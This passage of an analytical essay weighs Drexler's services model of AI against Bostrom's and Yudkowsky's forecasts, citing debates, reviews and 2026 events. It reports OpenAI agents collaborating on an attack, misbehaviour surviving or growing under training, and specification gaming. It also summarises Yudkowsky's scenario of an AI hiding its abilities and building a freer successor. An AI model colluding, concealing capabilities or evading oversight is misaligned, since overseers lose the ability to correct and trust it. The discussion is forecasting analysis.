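The arithmetic is correct, but it measures only how much information the models can store together. Ten thousand small models could store far more than one large model and still fail to diagnose why a training run became unstable, if that takes reasoning that none of them can do. AlphaEvolve got better results as its underlying models improved, which suggests that a research system can't always substitute many weak models for a strong one.

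Drexler gives a sensible explanation of why laboratories had mostly chosen general models over specialized ones. Building a specialized model takes people who know the subject, and they rarely know machine learning. Somebody also has to coordinate the specialized models. In June 2025, he believed that AI was removing both obstacles. That may be happening elsewhere, but the laboratories' research agents still ran mainly on general models in 2026.

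Drexler's best example was Biomni, a biomedical system from Stanford in which a language model directs 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. It is closer to what he predicted than Google's co-scientist, because some of its software contains separately trained models. His evidence about the wider industry was much weaker, consisting largely of a paragraph that Claude had condensed from another AI-generated report. He told readers he hadn't verified the paragraph and that they shouldn't cite it as fact. In a footnote he admitted that in 2019 he "had no idea" how strong and general language models could become, but maintained that his broader picture still held.

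By January 2026 Drexler was more confident, writing in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that compound systems with many components "have become dominant" and that his framework had anticipated this. Yet in June 2025 *Beyond Monoliths*, which also favours specialised models, had argued against "the prevailing approach" of building ever-larger general models. Both descriptions can be accurate, because laboratories build compound products around large general models, but only the compound structure supports Drexler's forecast.

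Drexler also claimed in the January article that practical systems "naturally" work against collusion, since their components compete with and criticise each other. Six months later, OpenAI's agents were sharing files and dividing up an attack. Drexler had listed specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of an objective but defeats its purpose, among the remaining risks, which he called engineering and governance problems. He can fairly count the break-in among those risks, but his claim about collusion is much harder to defend.

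Drexler's most useful untested forecast is about automated research. In *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation*, he expects efforts to automate AI development to succeed, and he says that thorough automation will require "complex, heterogeneous machinery", with language models and a range of other trained models. OpenAI's automated researcher, planned for March 2028, could test this. If it consists of many copies of one model and some ordinary software, Drexler will again have overestimated the need for a variety of models.

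### What the rivals predicted

Bostrom described a self-improving agent more to analyze a danger than to predict when one would be built. No laboratory is known to have built one, but this is only weak evidence against his account, because its decisive events begin when a machine surpasses people, and AI hasn't yet done so at research.

Yudkowsky was more specific in a 2017 Facebook comment, where he described how he thought an AI disaster would really happen, while warning that prediction is hard. In his scenario, people at a company are training a research AI, perhaps only to obey orders safely. It is made of neural networks whose preferences nobody can easily read, and parts of it modify themselves. Some of their colleagues are working on a safer but much less powerful version. The more powerful system misbehaves repeatedly and its developers patch each problem, but some bad strategies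 survive because they arise where the developers can't easily see them.

Eventually the system learns what its developers don't want to hear, and they scale it up. When somebody suggests slowing down, somebody else points out that China and Russia have stolen a six-month-old copy of the code. The system starts hiding some of its abilities and builds another agent, which improves itself more freely. The world ends up rearranged to suit a goal that nobody intended.

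The early part of this story resembles OpenAI's 2026 incidents more closely than anything in the 2019 report does. In both, internal research models had learned to behave badly in training, and staff saw a warning but let the work continue.

The later part of Yudkowsky's story has not happened. Investigators of the July incident found that the agents' actions rarely seemed intended to deceive people, and no laboratory has reported a model that rewrites itself and hides its progress. The story also has many steps, and all of them must occur for it to come true. If it had twelve independent steps, each with an 80% chance, the whole story would have about a 7% chance (0.8¹²). Yudkowsky deserves credit for the steps that occurred, but they don't make the ending likely by themselves.

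The economist Robin Hanson had offered another possibility in a debate with Yudkowsky. His *Fund UberTool?* describes an imaginary company whose tools help improve one another. The company sells a few minor patents but keeps its main improvements for its own toolmakers. A laboratory whose coding agents help its staff build better coding agents is in a similar position, except that it also sells the agents. Hanson's company can improve its tools without a self-improving agent, so Drexler was not the first to describe that kind of progress.

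### Who deserves the credit?

In 2023, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that copies of GPT-4 were close to being one system. He was debating Matthew Barnett, who had raised the foundation-model objection, and they also disagreed about whether Drexler or Yudkowsky had forecast better. Kokotajlo thought well of much of Drexler's work but considered it "totally backwards" to give that work more credit as a forecast than Yudkowsky's.

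His main reason was that an AI capable of taking over would be better described as one agent than as an ecosystem of services. He thought GPT-4 was already closer to a single agent than someone who accepted the 2019 report would have expected. He also gave Drexler no credit for predicting that AI would help human researchers improve AI, because everyone in the debate expected that as an early stage. He thought the system itself would later do more and more of this work.

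Barnett replied that he saw little to admire in Yudkowsky's comment. He said it had been fairly obvious in 2017 that neural networks would be hard to understand, though he agreed that Drexler had probably exaggerated how transparent a system of services would be. He found the story's self-improvement too local because it took place inside one network during training. He expected AI to assist researchers until people gradually became unnecessary. He saw no significant evidence of hidden agents that plot during training, and he thought training would favour models that displayed their abilities over those that concealed them.

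Kokotajlo was right that nobody earns credit for a prediction their rivals share, but Yudkowsky loses some credit by the same rule, as Barnett's remark about neural networks shows. On the smaller set of points where they really disagreed, Barnett has been right so far about how AI improves, since the laboratories' models assist people and help to train separate successors. Kokotajlo was right that the field was moving towards a few large general models. His worry about what such models would do when they acted together also looks better founded after July 2026 than it did in 2023, when Barnett could reasonably call GPT-4 "just a bounded service".

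The largest unresolved disagreement is over how fast AI will progress. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo gives a probability above 50% to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that leaves AI more competent than any human expert. The researcher Ege Erdil puts it at around 20%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) predicts that models will become central to AI development but that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

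An intelligence explosion would not by itself support Yudkowsky's view over Drexler's, because both thought one plausible. Which view it supported would depend on whether an AI rewrote itself or a laboratory used many agents to design, train and test a series of separate successors.

Kokotajlo gave Drexler credit for one bold prediction that is not in the 2019 report. He said Drexler had long forecast a singularity, or runaway technological change, for 2026. By late November 2026, it had not happened.

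### How a reader understood the report in 2019

People can reinterpret a vague forecast after the event, so it helps to know how somebody understood it beforehand. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) is a sympathetic account written seven months after Drexler published his model. Alexander took Drexler to mean that services would be separate programs, and that asking a service that ran presidential campaigns to design a rocket would be like asking Photoshop to run a spreadsheet. Alexander saw no reason for anyone to write a single AI that could both translate languages and play Go.

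Alexander also inferred that automating every part of AI research would be "a weird idiosyncratic project that wouldn't be anybody's first choice". OpenAI has since made it a main company goal. The mistake was largely his, because the 2019 report treats automating AI research as the main route to advanced AI. But he was a careful reader, so his misunderstanding suggests that the report's best prediction was easy to miss.

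Several of Alexander's doubts about the model have proved more accurate than his summary of it. He pointed out that some tasks, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from and seem to need common sense drawn from thousands of other subjects. Drexler answered that a system with such broad knowledge could still provide a service. Developers have needed broad systems, as Alexander suspected, but so far they have mostly used them to provide services, which is consistent with Drexler's answer.

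Alexander also wondered whether agents might be easier to train than services. He imagined AI learning in simulated worlds and acquiring drives as animals did, perhaps without its designers noticing. The leading models instead learned first from text. Still, the habits OpenAI discovered in its training records after July are a mild version of what he feared, because they came from training and nobody had intended them.

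His best question was whether intelligence requires agency. People decide what to look at, which books to read and which part of a problem to try first, and he asked whether systems that make such choices would eventually outperform those that don't. Research agents now choose which files to open and which experiment to run next, which is much of why they are useful. He also expected pressure to build fully independent agents, and said he didn't understand why Drexler disagreed. Customers have so far wanted agents that finish assigned work, so it is still unclear whether he was right about that pressure.

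### A concept that stretches

Whether Drexler did better than his rivals depends heavily on what counts as a service. In *My agents are working. Are yours?* (Clark, 2026), Jack Clark of Anthropic credits him with seeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a collection of services rather than an independent agent. The newsletter also describes an afternoon's work that shows how debatable that distinction is.

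Clark asked Claude to collect almost ten years of his newsletters and make them searchable. In less than an hour, Claude mapped and copied his website, downloaded software, converted the text so that a program could search it by meaning, and built an interface. For years he had wanted Claude to do this, and he notes that a year earlier it could do the separate steps but couldn't chain them together.

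Whether this case supports the services model depends on how strictly the model is read. On a loose reading, the case confirms it, because Claude completed a bounded task for a client, Clark. A strict reading requires a service to run on a substantially distinct system with its own job. The case then counts against the model, because one general system did work that Drexler expected several specialists to share.

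The loose reading excludes almost nothing. Clark plans to build "lieutenant agents" that hand out work while he sleeps, and a defender of the model could call them coordination services. He also expects agents to work increasingly "of their own free will", for his ends and theirs, and even those could count as services as long as he still got something from them. The model also places almost no limit on who owns the systems. One defender recalled Drexler saying that he could easily imagine the whole ecosystem on one floor of DeepMind's building.

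When two theories give different probabilities to an event and the event occurs, the odds between them change by the ratio of those probabilities. Suppose the strict services model gave a 20% chance to one general model doing most of the machines' research, and Yudkowsky's picture gave it 60%. The odds on Drexler's model would then fall to a third of what they were. On the loose reading, his model might also have given the event 60%, and the odds would not change. But this evidence then couldn't count in favor of his model either, so anyone who uses the loose reading to protect Drexler from criticism must also give up the credit that Clark wants to give him.

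These percentages are invented because Drexler supplied none. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he calls his work "not an exercise in prediction" and writes that "Predictions and odds are for spectators". Declining to give odds is reasonable for somebody who wants to widen the options people consider, but it fits badly with his claim, in the same article, that the framework had anticipated the direction of AI.

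Drexler's readers disagree about how much this matters. The essay *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* credits him with showing why the recursive improvement of AI looks "much more inevitable" than self-improvement. In a discussion of the essay, a commenter praised his 1986 prediction of a global hypertext system within a decade, said Drexler had since almost entirely stopped predicting when technologies would arrive, and recommended reading him to learn what is possible. Another commenter complained that his newsletter relied on big, vague metaphors that didn't explain any mechanisms. That complaint is too harsh for his argument about training costs, which has a clear mechanism, but fair to some of his broader claims about intelligence as a resource.

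The rivals' terms have also broadened. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes recursive self-improvement as "when AI systems help train their successors". Drexler contrasted that process with self-improvement, so under this definition his prediction would count as a success for the theory he argued against. The evidence can also be interpreted in different ways. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop, notes that some observers see the use of AI in research as a sign of coming full automation, while others see it as an ordinary extension of software tools.

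### A reading that could have failed

A forecaster can reduce the problem by saying what would prove a framework wrong. *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine-learning conference, defends the view of AI as a "normal technology" provided that no discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement. People can still disagree about what counts as a discontinuity, but they know what kind of development would count against the view.

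Drexler could have set such conditions for the services model in 2019. A fair version would apply once AI writes most of the code at a leading laboratory, and would make four predictions about that laboratory. First, separately trained specialists would do most of AI's share of the research. Second, people would assign most of the tasks, and the tasks would end. Third, systems in use would keep fixed weights until a tested replacement arrived. Fourth, further training would make the systems stray from their tasks less often. Each prediction could have turned out false, and each has some basis in what Drexler wrote.

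| Prediction | Bostrom and Yudkowsky | What happened by autumn 2026 | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists do most of the work | Expected one general system | General models do most of it | The rivals |
| People assign tasks that end | Expected the AI to pursue its own goals eventually | People assign nearly all of them | Drexler, so far |
| Weights stay fixed between releases | Expected self-modification | They generally stay fixed | Drexler, so far |
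| Training reduces straying | Expected misbehaviour to survive training | Some kinds increased in runs that OpenAI reviewed | The rivals |

Two successes each is a more even result than Clark's praise or Kokotajlo's criticism would suggest. The tie means little, though, because somebody else could choose different predictions or weight them differently. Drexler is probably more useful for predicting how laboratories will organise research, since he described the division of work between people and machines in far more detail. Yudkowsky's Facebook comment was the better guide to whether the machines will follow instructions, even though its ending has not come true.

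Drexler's two successes are also less secure than his failures. Bostrom and Yudkowsky expected humans to lose control late in the process, so it is only weak evidence against them that people still assign tasks in 2026. An automated researcher that chose its own questions, or a model that kept learning after release, could reverse both results. But even after a later shift to specialist models, it would still be true that general models came first and took over most of the coding.
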